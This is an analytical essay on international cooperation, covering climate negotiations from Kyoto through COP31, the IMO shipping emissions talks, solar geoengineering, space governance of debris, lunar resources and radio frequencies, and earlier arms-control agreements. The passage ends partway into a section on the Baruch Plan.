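At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* describes the convention's aim as preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The convention did not define "dangerous" or set a binding emissions limit for any country. Its members have met almost every year since 1995 at a conference called the COP. They have never agreed on voting rules, so they work under draft rules of procedure and decide by consensus, which lets a few determined governments block almost any decision.

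The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrial countries binding emissions targets, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008–2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. That penalty applied only to countries that stayed in the protocol. Canada was far above its target when it gave notice of withdrawal in 2011, and it never made up the shortfall. Japan and Russia remained members but refused targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created the second period came into force on 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

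Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 but failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. In the final hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political accord instead. Several countries objected, so the full conference only "took note" of it. Under the accord, each country would set its own target, and rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020. The Paris Agreement adopted the idea of self-set targets six years later, although many people had seen the Copenhagen conference as a disaster. Rich countries reached the $100 billion two years late.

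### How Paris pledges work

Every member of the Paris Agreement must submit a pledge, formally a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Each government chooses its target and how to express it. It is legally required to submit the pledge and pursue policies towards it, but not to hit the target. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last.

Members report on their emissions and progress every two years, and experts review the reports. Every five years a global stocktake compares everyone's efforts with the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The first stocktake ended in 2023 with a call for countries to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems, and governments were meant to use the results when they wrote their pledges for 2035. A compliance committee can ask a government why its pledge is late, but it cannot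 punish anyone.

Most governments missed the 10 February 2025 deadline for 2035 pledges; about a dozen of the 195 members had filed one by then. By the end of that September, 60 had submitted or announced one, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. By 9 November 2026 the number was 163, according to a draft decision for the 2026 conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Peer pressure seems to get nearly all members to file eventually, which is more than many voluntary schemes achieve.

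The delay also made the pledges' total effect hard to judge. In 2025 the UN had to model the missing pledges, and it estimated that all pledges together would cut emissions by 10% by 2035. A year later it had pledges from 154 countries and no longer counted the United States. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that the estimate fell to 6%, or 9% if countries also met targets that depended on conditions such as foreign aid. Scientists think limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60% from 2019 levels.

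### Warming and emissions since Paris

How much the outlook has improved depends on who is counting.

| Projected warming by 2100 | Around the time of Paris | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Climate Action Tracker, current policies** | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| **UN Environment Programme** | 3–3.5°C | 2.8°C under current policies |
| **Draft decision for the 2026 conference** | "More than 4°C" in some projections | About 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges |

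The draft's comparison is the most flattering because it compares a projection from before the agreement with one that assumes every government will keep its promises. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses national policies, offers the cleanest comparison because both of its figures are based on current policies. NewClimate Institute's *CAT Global Update* (2025) gives the earlier figure, and Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives the later one. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, gives the earlier UN Environment Programme (UNEP) range.

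Small year-to-year changes in warming projections mean little. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell by 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025, but its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that improvement to a change in method.

Emissions are still close to their highest level. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* (2026) puts them at 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, more than 50% above the 1990 level. They grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2025. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9% higher, at roughly 64 billion tonnes. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

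UNEP also compares the new pledges with what the agreement's goals would require. All the figures are cuts from 2025 levels.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| **New pledges, if countries keep them** | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| **Staying below 2°C** | 11% | 24% |
| **Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 with the least overshoot** | 18% | 45% |

The world can no longer stay within 1.5°C. In the best case UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

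### What Paris caused and what cheap solar caused

Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute takes the fall from 3.6°C as evidence that "the Paris Agreement works". In Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, credits the agreement with helping to steer national policies and expectations. This is plausible, because a carmaker deciding whether to build a battery factory cares about what governments will want in fifteen years, and in the agreement nearly 200 governments announced that they wanted lower emissions. The agreement also gave ministers and courts a target to hold their own governments to.

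On the other reading, the technology would have become cheap anyway. Solar panel prices had already fallen about 80% between 2009 and 2015, mostly because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. China had its own reasons to continue, including smog, energy security and a large export industry. UNEP finds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Forecasters who underestimated solar power in 2015 overestimated future warming, so part of the improvement since then may come from correcting their forecasts.

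American policy shows that membership in the Paris Agreement can matter little compared with domestic politics. The United States was a member both when Congress passed large clean-energy subsidies in 2022 and when it cut most of them back in 2025.

It is very hard to separate these causes statistically. Researchers could compare countries with Kyoto targets to countries without them, but nearly every country joined Paris, leaving few for comparison. The timing offers a few clues. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies had already dropped to 2.7°C by 2021, and it is 2.7°C again in 2026 after a brief dip to 2.6°C in 2025. If the cycle of stocktakes and rising pledges were driving policy, the outlook should have improved after the first stocktake in 2023. Instead, the projection based on countries' 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C throughout the new round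 of pledges. Falling technology prices don't easily explain the stall either, since solar panels and batteries kept getting cheaper after 2021. Rising energy demand and new fossil fuel projects cancelled out much of the gain.

On this evidence, the Paris Agreement probably helped spread policies that cheaper technology had made attractive, but it has so far done little to make governments adopt expensive ones. That would fit Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which reviewing pledges increased what players promised more than what they contributed.

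### What happened when the United States left

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal lasted from November 2020 to February 2021. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country will leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The second withdrawal is more serious because the United States is also leaving the convention, and only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. A future president would have to rejoin both, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would need to approve the convention again.

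The Paris Agreement did not collapse when the United States withdrew, although some game theorists assume that a treaty will collapse when an important member leaves. Nearly all of the 163 new pledges arrived after President Trump ordered the second withdrawal in January 2025. The United States sent no delegation to the 2025 or 2026 conference, but Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, counted 197 nations represented at the 2026 conference. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledges adds only 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming.

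That small number is partly bad news, because losing the pledges of the world's second-largest emitter would matter more if other countries' pledges did not also fall far short. It also does not account for lost funding, as the United States has stopped helping vulnerable countries pay for climate measures and has cut its support for climate research.

Other countries did not do more to make up for the U.S. retreat. Climate Action Tracker reports that several governments are slowing down, and that Canada and New Zealand, like the United States, are rolling back policies. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected people to judge the 2026 conference by who took the United States' place, but no single country did.

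### Belém and Antalya

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries wanted a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels. Oil producers and others refused, and the final decision did not mention fossil fuels. It did call for efforts to triple climate adaptation funding by 2035. Brazil promised to write a voluntary roadmap outside the formal talks. This was a typical compromise, in which everyone accepted a weak text and the countries that wanted more pursued it outside the talks.

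A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries stopped accepting weak texts. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that in the final hours they rejected the Turkish and Australian organisers' proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels. The conference ended two days late, on 22 November, without an overall agreement.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of the "Antalya pact" at COP31. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, fault the EU for threatening to walk out when many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak promises of money. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group of countries that blocked any language on fossil fuels. Both accounts describe the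 same deadlock, in which each side used the consensus rule to veto the other's wording.

Countries still agreed on 36 agenda items at COP31, by the Turkish hosts' count, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, although Carbon Brief describes the main results as fairly limited or procedural. The talks on cutting emissions faster, and on what a pledge should contain, ended without agreement. The draft rules of procedure automatically place those items on the next conference's agenda. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to a global goal of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. More activity is moving into such coalitions, which reluctant countries cannot block but do not have to join.

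### The shipping framework

Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, mostly on voyages between countries, so national pledges largely leave them out. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, tried to fill the gap with its Net-Zero Framework, which would have been legally binding and put a price on emissions.

The framework set two limits on the emissions a ship causes per unit of energy it uses, and both would tighten each year from 2028. A ship would pay nothing if it met the stricter limit, $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits, and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go into a fund to reward clean ships and help developing countries. Port inspectors could enforce the rules because ships have to call at ports.

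IMO members can vote, unlike members of the climate convention, and in April 2025 they approved the draft framework by 63 votes to 16. Before the October meeting that was to adopt it formally, the United States threatened visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions against countries that supported it. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Sabel and Victor argued that weak agreements grow when somebody powerful threatens those who hold back, but the United States threatened the supporters instead.

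The framework was still largely intact in September 2026 (Schuler 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). But on 4 December the IMO ended another meeting without voting on it. Arsenio Dominguez, the agency's secretary-general, explained that he feared forcing a decision at the expense of unity would complicate later work on the detailed rules (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

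Members instead approved an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes. A single limit would replace the two, then split into two at an unspecified later date. Companies that exceeded the limit could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on the investment. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Tonga complained that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

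Lindblom might have approved of the new outline, which keeps the talks going, starts gently and may include regular reviews. The drawback is that shipowners still do not know which fuel to buy for vessels that will sail for 25 years, and their trade association, the International Chamber of Shipping, says it urgently needs certainty.

The United States did more damage to the shipping talks by taking part than to the Paris Agreement by leaving. The Paris Agreement is built on voluntary pledges, so losing a member hurts it only a little. The shipping talks were about a binding rule, which gave its opponents a reason to stay and oppose it.

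### Solar geoengineering, where one state could act for all

Cutting emissions requires getting enough countries to act, while the challenge with solar geoengineering may be to keep countries from acting. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, cooling the world by about half a degree for a year or so.

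Stratospheric aerosol injection could also be cheap. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year during its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem. If three countries want cooling of 0, 0.3 and 1 degree, the third can provide the full degree by itself, and the others have no easy way to undo it. The country that wants the most cooling therefore determines how much everyone gets, even if most would have chosen less.

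Solar geoengineering is also poorly suited to trial and error. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so a cooling programme has to continue for as long as the greenhouse gases remain. If a war or an economic collapse stopped it suddenly, most of the warming it had masked would return within about a decade. It would also be hard to prove that the programme caused a regional drought, because the drought might have happened anyway.

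Governments have written no treaty specifically for geoengineering in the atmosphere. A 1977 convention bans changing the environment as a weapon but allows peaceful uses. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention asked governments not to carry out geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, apart from small-scale research. The request is not binding, and the United States has not joined the convention. In 2013 governments adopted a binding amendment on geoengineering at sea, but it had not taken effect a decade later because too few had ratified it, and it does not cover the atmosphere.

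Switzerland twice made the modest request that the UN Environment Assembly commission an expert assessment of geoengineering. It withdrew its first proposal in 2019, when opponents included the United States and Saudi Arabia, and a similar one in 2024, when several African countries wanted a firmer stand against using the technology. These attempts produced almost no coordination, even by a minimal standard.

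Private companies have begun work on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, without waiting for international agreement. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico without seeking permission, and the Mexican government then announced a ban. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles. A large country could cool the planet on its own, though neither company could, and each extra tenth of a degree of warming gives some government a better reason to try.

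### How far small steps have got

Climate is a clear example of muddling through, although one case cannot prove that the pattern is common. The Kyoto targets were the main departure from this pattern, and governments returned to small voluntary steps after little more than a decade.

The record more strongly supports the claim that muddling through is the baseline. The process has continued after Copenhagen, two American withdrawals and the collapse in Antalya, and the shipping talks now have another text and another meeting. A forecast of more conferences and pledges would have been right for most of the past 34 years, but a forecast of steady progress would have been wrong, because the outlook did not improve for five years while the meetings continued.

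This record is easier to judge than most because governments set their own standard in 2015. They will miss 1.5°C, and their current policies would miss 2°C by a wide margin. Avoiding nearly a degree of further warming would still be an enormous benefit, even if the Paris Agreement is responsible for only part of it. But it would be little comfort to Tuvalu, whose foreign minister now talks of taking the dispute over shipping to the International Court of Justice.

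Countries renew their climate pledges every five years. UNEP calculates that five years of emissions at today's level add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air and 0.1°C to peak warming, so the next round of pledges cannot simply make up for a disappointing one. Even on the best path still open, people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes from the air to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. That equals eight years of current emissions, and nobody knows whether they can do it.

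## The space record from 1967 to 2026

Space law began with two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, who settled most of a binding treaty between themselves, whereas nearly every country took part in the climate talks from the start. Governments concluded the last of the five UN space treaties in 1979. Since then they have relied mainly on guidelines, accords and pledges, while many more countries and companies have reached orbit. The record only partly supports the conclusion that these growing numbers made treaties impossible.

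### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids and allows

Both superpowers submitted drafts of the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966, and governments began signing the treaty the following January. They could move quickly because the UN had already adopted many of the treaty's principles in a non-binding resolution in 1963. According to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, the treaty repeats some of them word for word.

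The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibits states from claiming any part of space as territory, including the Moon. States may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, or build military bases on the Moon. They are responsible for what their companies do in space, and they must consult one another before any activity that could harmfully interfere with the activities of others.

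The Outer Space Treaty does not mention debris or settle whether a company may own what it mines. It allows conventional weapons in orbit and does not ban missiles fired at satellites from the ground. The Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty* points out that the treaty has no compliance measures. States may visit one another's stations on the Moon, though none have been built.

The superpowers probably gave up little by banning nuclear weapons in orbit, since missiles on land and in submarines were more accurate and easier to control. The ban is now under more strain. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied this, but vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. In 2025 the United States announced Golden Dome, a missile shield that would include interceptors in orbit. The treaty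 allows these interceptors as long as they carry no nuclear warheads.

### Why few states joined the Moon Agreement

The 1979 Moon Agreement tried to settle who could profit from mining. It calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible. The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for poor countries and for those that had contributed to exploration.

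A country able to mine the Moon would therefore have had to accept rules that nobody had written yet. Finnigan (2023) explains that countries with mining companies dislike this top-down approach because it could hold back the industry and delay missions for years. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union joined. Poor countries had more to gain, but few of them joined, probably because a share in lunar mining was worth very little in 1979.

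A declassified American memo from 1971, quoted in McGill University's commentary, suggests a more cynical explanation. It records a consensus that the Soviets had proposed the treaty "largely as a time consumer" for the UN's space committee, and that the United States would support it. But the memo predates the final text by eight years, so it is better evidence of how the talks began than of why governments rejected the result.

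The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties, none of them a leading space power. Saudi Arabia was also a party, but it gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* records that it left a year later. It was the first state to withdraw from a UN space treaty. It gave no reason, but it had signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring the Moon, less than six months before giving notice. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, suggests that it had joined the Moon Agreement as a hedge, so that it could take part if governments ever discussed property rights in space.

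### Guidelines, accords and two plans for the Moon

Space agencies dealt with debris themselves. In 2002 a committee of agencies, including those of the United States, Russia and China, published guidelines in which it asked operators to prevent explosions, release less debris and avoid collisions. It also asked them to remove satellites and rocket stages from low orbit, below 2,000 kilometres, within 25 years of the end of their missions. The UN endorsed similar guidelines in 2007.

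In 2019, after almost a decade of work, the UN's space committee adopted 21 voluntary guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. They cover national regulation, safe operations, international cooperation and research, and they encourage governments to share contact details and orbital data. The committee's members could not agree on seven other draft guidelines.

The committee works by consensus, so any member can block a text. It had 28 members when it negotiated the Outer Space Treaty and has 110 now. The United States, the leading space power, would probably resist a new treaty even in a much smaller committee. In the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, held in 2026, the American delegate said that the fundamental issues needed no further binding agreements. The delegate also objected to the word "sustainable"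 and complained that disputes over the UN's development goals had repeatedly threatened the adoption of the committee's reports.

A government can make guidelines binding on its own companies through national law without anyone else's consent. In 2022 the American communications regulator cut the limit for clearing low orbit from 25 years to five for the satellites it licenses. In 2023 it fined Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite too close to the geostationary ring, where satellites stay above one point on the equator. Malaysia has fully enforced its space law since January 2025, and the European Union was negotiating a common Space Act in 2026. However, operators may avoid strict national rules by looking for a country with easier ones.

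The Artemis Accords avoid the consensus rule because countries sign them one by one. Eight countries signed in 2020. Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino joined later (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*), and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). By then, sixteen countries had signed in about six months.

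The Accords are not binding, and some signatories, such as San Marino, have no Moon programme to restrain, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much the Accords constrain states. They may matter more for settling the question that the Moon Agreement left for later. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* quotes the clause in which signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". If enough countries mine on that basis and few object, the practice could become customary law. Finnigan considers this a more organic path than a new regime, though it gives the first miners most of the influence over the rules.

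China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. In 2021 they announced their own International Lunar Research Station, which they hope to have working near the Moon's south pole by about 2035, and about a dozen other countries have joined. Thailand and Senegal have joined both groups, so joining one does not yet rule out joining the other. The American programme also plans to land near the south pole, where the most useful sites combine long hours of sunlight with nearby ice. If both groups chose the same crater, they would have only the Outer Space Treaty's general duty to consult. A UN working group is discussing principles for space resources, but it has no mandate to decide who gets which site.

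### Pledges against destroying satellites

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile, producing more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. That June NASA had to move its Terra satellite to avoid one of them, according to *NASA's Terra Satellite Moved to Avoid Chinese ASAT Debris*. The United States destroyed a satellite in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. The Russian test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules.

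Debris in lower orbits falls sooner because the thin air there slows it more. China destroyed its satellite at about 850 kilometres, and many of the fragments are still in orbit. Russia destroyed its satellite below 500 kilometres, and ESA (2025) shows that the number of its fragments falling back to Earth peaked in 2022 and has since declined.

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles against satellites. Thirty-six other countries had made the same pledge by the end of 2023. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the pledge, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Of the four countries that have carried out such tests, only the United States has made the pledge. China and Russia prefer a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States rejects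 this because it would be hard to verify and would not cover ground-based missiles.

The pledge covers testing, but countries may keep the missiles and may still jam satellites or blind them with lasers. No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile between the Russian test and the end of 2025. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because at the earlier rate of four tests in 15 years, a four-year gap would occur by chance about one time in three.

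### How crowded orbit has become

The European Space Agency's (ESA) yearly survey of objects in orbit counted more than 300 launches and 4,000 new satellites in 2025 (ESA, 2026). By 2 November 2026, about 15,800 satellites were working and surveillance networks were tracking about 47,360 objects of all kinds, according to a separate ESA tally (ESA, 2026). Using models, ESA estimates another 1.5 million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimetres across, most of them too small to track but large enough to wreck a satellite.

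Most of the growth comes from SpaceX. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reports that the company's Starlink network has 11,041 active satellites, about two-thirds of the world's total. China has 1,434.

The next table gives ESA's estimates of how many objects operators cleared from busy orbits at the end of their missions. The ranges cover yearly rates over roughly the last decade, and the higher rates are mostly recent. The estimates exclude objects in low orbits that would fall in time without any action. Near the geostationary ring, operators clear a satellite by moving it out of the way, usually to a higher orbit.

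| | Operator tried | Succeeded | Succeeded under a five-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellites in low orbit** | 20–85% | 5–85% | 5–65% |
| **Rocket stages in low orbit** | 50–95% | 45–90% | 30–80% |
| **Satellites near the geostationary ring** | 85–100% | 70–90% | Does not apply |

Compliance with the guidelines has clearly improved, especially in low orbit. Operators now control the descent of more than 65% of rocket stages, up from 10% a decade ago. The guidelines explain only part of the improvement, because companies also have commercial reasons to fly satellites low, such as faster connections. Nearly 90% of satellites in large networks fly low enough to fall within 25 years even if they fail. However, among satellites that have ended their missions since 2020, only 57% of those over a tonne will come down within 25 years, compared with at least 86% of lighter ones.

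Since 2023, ESA has required its own projects to meet the five-year limit. But ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* found that, in reviews up to January 2026, only 57% of the missions ESA contributes to were closely aligned with the agency's stricter policy.

### Why debris can grow without new launches

In 1978, the NASA scientist Donald Kessler and his colleague Burton Cour-Palais warned that collisions in orbit create fragments, which cause more collisions. The number of objects grows if collisions create fragments faster than air drag removes them.

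Suppose, with invented numbers, that drag removes 1% of the objects in a band of altitudes each year, that any two objects there have a one in 100 million chance of colliding in a year, and that each collision creates 1,000 fragments. Doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide, but only doubles the number of objects that drag removes.

| Objects in the band | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
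|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected collisions per year** | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| **New fragments per year** | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| **Objects removed by drag per year** | 10 | 20 | 40 |

The band slowly clears if it holds fewer than 2,000 objects, but above that threshold it keeps filling even if all launches stop. At 4,000 objects the first collision would still take about 12 years on average, so operators could cross the threshold long before they noticed any harm. Real objects differ in size and altitude, which makes the threshold much harder to locate.

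ESA ran 100 simulations of the next 200 years under each of two assumptions. If launches stopped after 2025, the amount of debris in low orbit would still probably grow. If present trends in launches, explosions and disposal continued, the long-term risk would be four times the level ESA treats as sustainable. ESA compares that level to the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit, but acknowledges that any such target is subjective. This target assumes the launch traffic of 2014 and a 90% success rate in clearing low orbit within 25 years.

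Better compliance is necessary but not enough. ESA says that even 90% success would not reduce the amount of debris, and that the rate needs to approach 100%. It estimates that 96% of the present risk in low orbit comes from objects that no longer work, with rocket stages accounting for about 65%. Rules for future missions do not remove stages that have been in orbit since the 1980s. ESA's estimate also assumes that operators will dispose of 90% of the satellites now working, so it may understate the share of risk from those satellites.

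Someone would have to remove old objects, but every operator at that altitude would benefit, which raises the free-rider problem. The state that registered an object keeps legal control over it, so nobody else may remove a Soviet rocket stage without Russia's permission. Governments may be reluctant to give permission, since a spacecraft that can grab a dead satellite can also grab a working one. In 2024 the Japanese company Astroscale flew a spacecraft to within about 15 metres of an old Japanese stage to prepare for a later removal mission.

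### How operators avoid collisions

The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns operators worldwide, including Chinese ones, when two objects are likely to pass close together. The operators then refine the estimate with their own data, and many move a satellite if the chance of a collision is above about one in 10,000. SpaceX reported about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, nearly all of them automatic.

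When two satellites are at risk of colliding, no international rule determines which one has to move. They may collide if neither moves, or if both move and steer into each other. This is mostly a coordination problem, like choosing a side of the road, although the satellite that moves also uses some fuel. In September 2019 ESA moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite. ESA (2019) describes this as its first manoeuvre to avoid a satellite in a large constellation. SpaceX later said that a fault in its alert system had kept its staff from seeing that the risk had increased.

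Rival governments have found even this simple kind of coordination difficult. China reported, in a 2021 note published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA, that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that it had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case. The Space Review reports that the Starlink satellite in the first incident also seems to have moved, apparently without the two sides contacting each other first.

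For years, when a NASA satellite and a Chinese one were due to pass close to each other, NASA would tell China, ask it to hold still and move the NASA satellite. On 1 October 2025 China's space agency offered to do the same for NASA for the first time, according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*. The message is notable because an American law, the Wolf Amendment, prevents most direct dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies. It also suggests that China can now track objects well enough to give warnings.

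China's message to NASA has not yet made coordination routine. That December a Starlink executive complained that a newly launched satellite from China had passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite without coordination. The US Commerce Department is developing a civilian warning service, according to Payload's *China Calls NASA On Orbital Conjunction*, but there is still no shared international system.

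### How states share radio frequencies

Two satellites that use the same frequency in the same part of the sky can drown out each other's signals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, prevents this through binding Radio Regulations, which its members revise every three or four years.

1. A government files the frequencies and orbit that a planned satellite or network will use, usually on behalf of a company.
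2. It negotiates with governments that filed earlier and whose satellites might suffer interference.
3. The ITU records the result in a master register, which protects the satellite against interference from later arrivals.
4. The operator must start using the frequencies within seven years of filing or lose the claim. Since 2019 large networks have also had to deploy 10% of their satellites within two more years, half within five and all of them within seven.

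The ITU checks satellite networks for radio interference but not for collision risk. It can therefore approve two networks in low orbit whose signals won't interfere but whose satellites will have to maneuver to avoid each other.

Countries without satellites resented the advantage that filing first gave others. In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above them, and Colombia repeated its claim in a formal declaration in 2024. Other states rejected the claims, but in 1988 ITU members reserved a geostationary position and some frequencies for every country. This compromise kept first come, first served in most frequency bands and gave latecomers a reason to stay in the system.

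The rules let governments claim far more than they will use, because filing is cheap. In 2021 Rwanda filed for a network of more than 300,000 satellites. The ITU also cannot fine anyone, which matters when interference is deliberate. In 2024 several European countries complained of interference, apparently from Russia, with their satellites, and the ITU could only ask Russia to stop.

### Where coordination works and where it does not

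Coordination in space depends more on what each participant gains than on how many have to take part.

| Problem | Who has to cooperate | What each gains by cooperating | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radio interference** | 194 states | Clear signals at once | Binding rules that states keep revising |
| **Close approaches** | Usually two operators | A satellite that survives the week | Frequent warnings, but no agreed right of way |
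| **Attacks on satellites** | Chiefly four states | Less debris, but fewer military options | A pledge that three of the four have not made |
| **Lunar resources** | Two main groups | Little until mining starts | Competing principles and no way to assign sites |
| **Old debris** | Chiefly Russia, the United States and China | A small share of a benefit that comes decades later | Almost no removal |

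The ITU has by far the most members and the strongest rules, while four states cannot agree to stop testing one kind of weapon. This fits the game theory, in which large groups hold together easily when no member gains by cheating. In the 2026 UN talks, Greece proposed the ITU as one model for governing space resources. A register of claims could work for lunar sites, since two mining operations in one crater would get in each other's way. The model suits ice less well, because ice is still valuable to whoever takes it by force or arrives first, while a frequency is useful only if others leave it alone.

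Satellite ownership is also concentrated, even as more countries enter space. An operator with one satellite bears almost none of the harm from its own debris, so it has little reason to spend money on disposal. SpaceX would bear most of the harm from debris in the orbits it dominates, around 500 kilometres up, so it has a strong reason to keep them clean even without a treaty. The old rocket stages that worry ESA most are clustered around 850 kilometres, where no company has a comparable stake and drag may take more than a century to remove them.

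## When states agreed to more than the minimum

States have sometimes gone well beyond pledges and guidelines. Rivals have scrapped battleships, counted each other's warheads and shut down a profitable industry. Anyone who expects muddling through to continue has to account for these cases. The table covers seven agreements and one failure. Because it includes only ambitious attempts, it can show what helped or hurt a deep agreement, but not how often states reach one.

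| | Trigger | States that mattered most | Verification | Main cost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | An unaffordable arms race | 5 | No inspectors, but battleships are hard to hide | Dozens of scrapped ships | Ended in 1936 |
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | The atomic bomb | 2 | An international body with full access | The American monopoly and the Soviet bomb programme | Failed |
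| **Partial Test Ban, 1963** | Fallout and the Cuban crisis | 3 | Detection from abroad | Small, since tests moved underground | In force |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | Fear that many more states would get the bomb | The superpowers and states able to build a bomb | International inspectors | Most members gave up the bomb | In force, with one withdrawal |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | The United States gave up these weapons in 1969 | 2 | None | Small for the United States; the Soviet Union cheated | In force |
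| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | Scientific warnings | A few producers, later China and India | Reports and air samples | Replacing the chemicals | In force and stricter |
| **New START, 2010** | The end of an earlier treaty | 2 | Inspectors at missile bases | A warhead limit about 30% lower | Expired in 2026 |
| **Iran nuclear deal, 2015** | Sanctions, and Iran's progress towards a bomb | 7 | Continuous monitoring | Iran lost two-thirds of its centrifuges; the others lifted sanctions | The United States left in 2018 |

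### The plan to hand over the bomb

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN with a plan to give an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. An earlier American draft had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI, a US Department of Energy archive, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no state could veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first.

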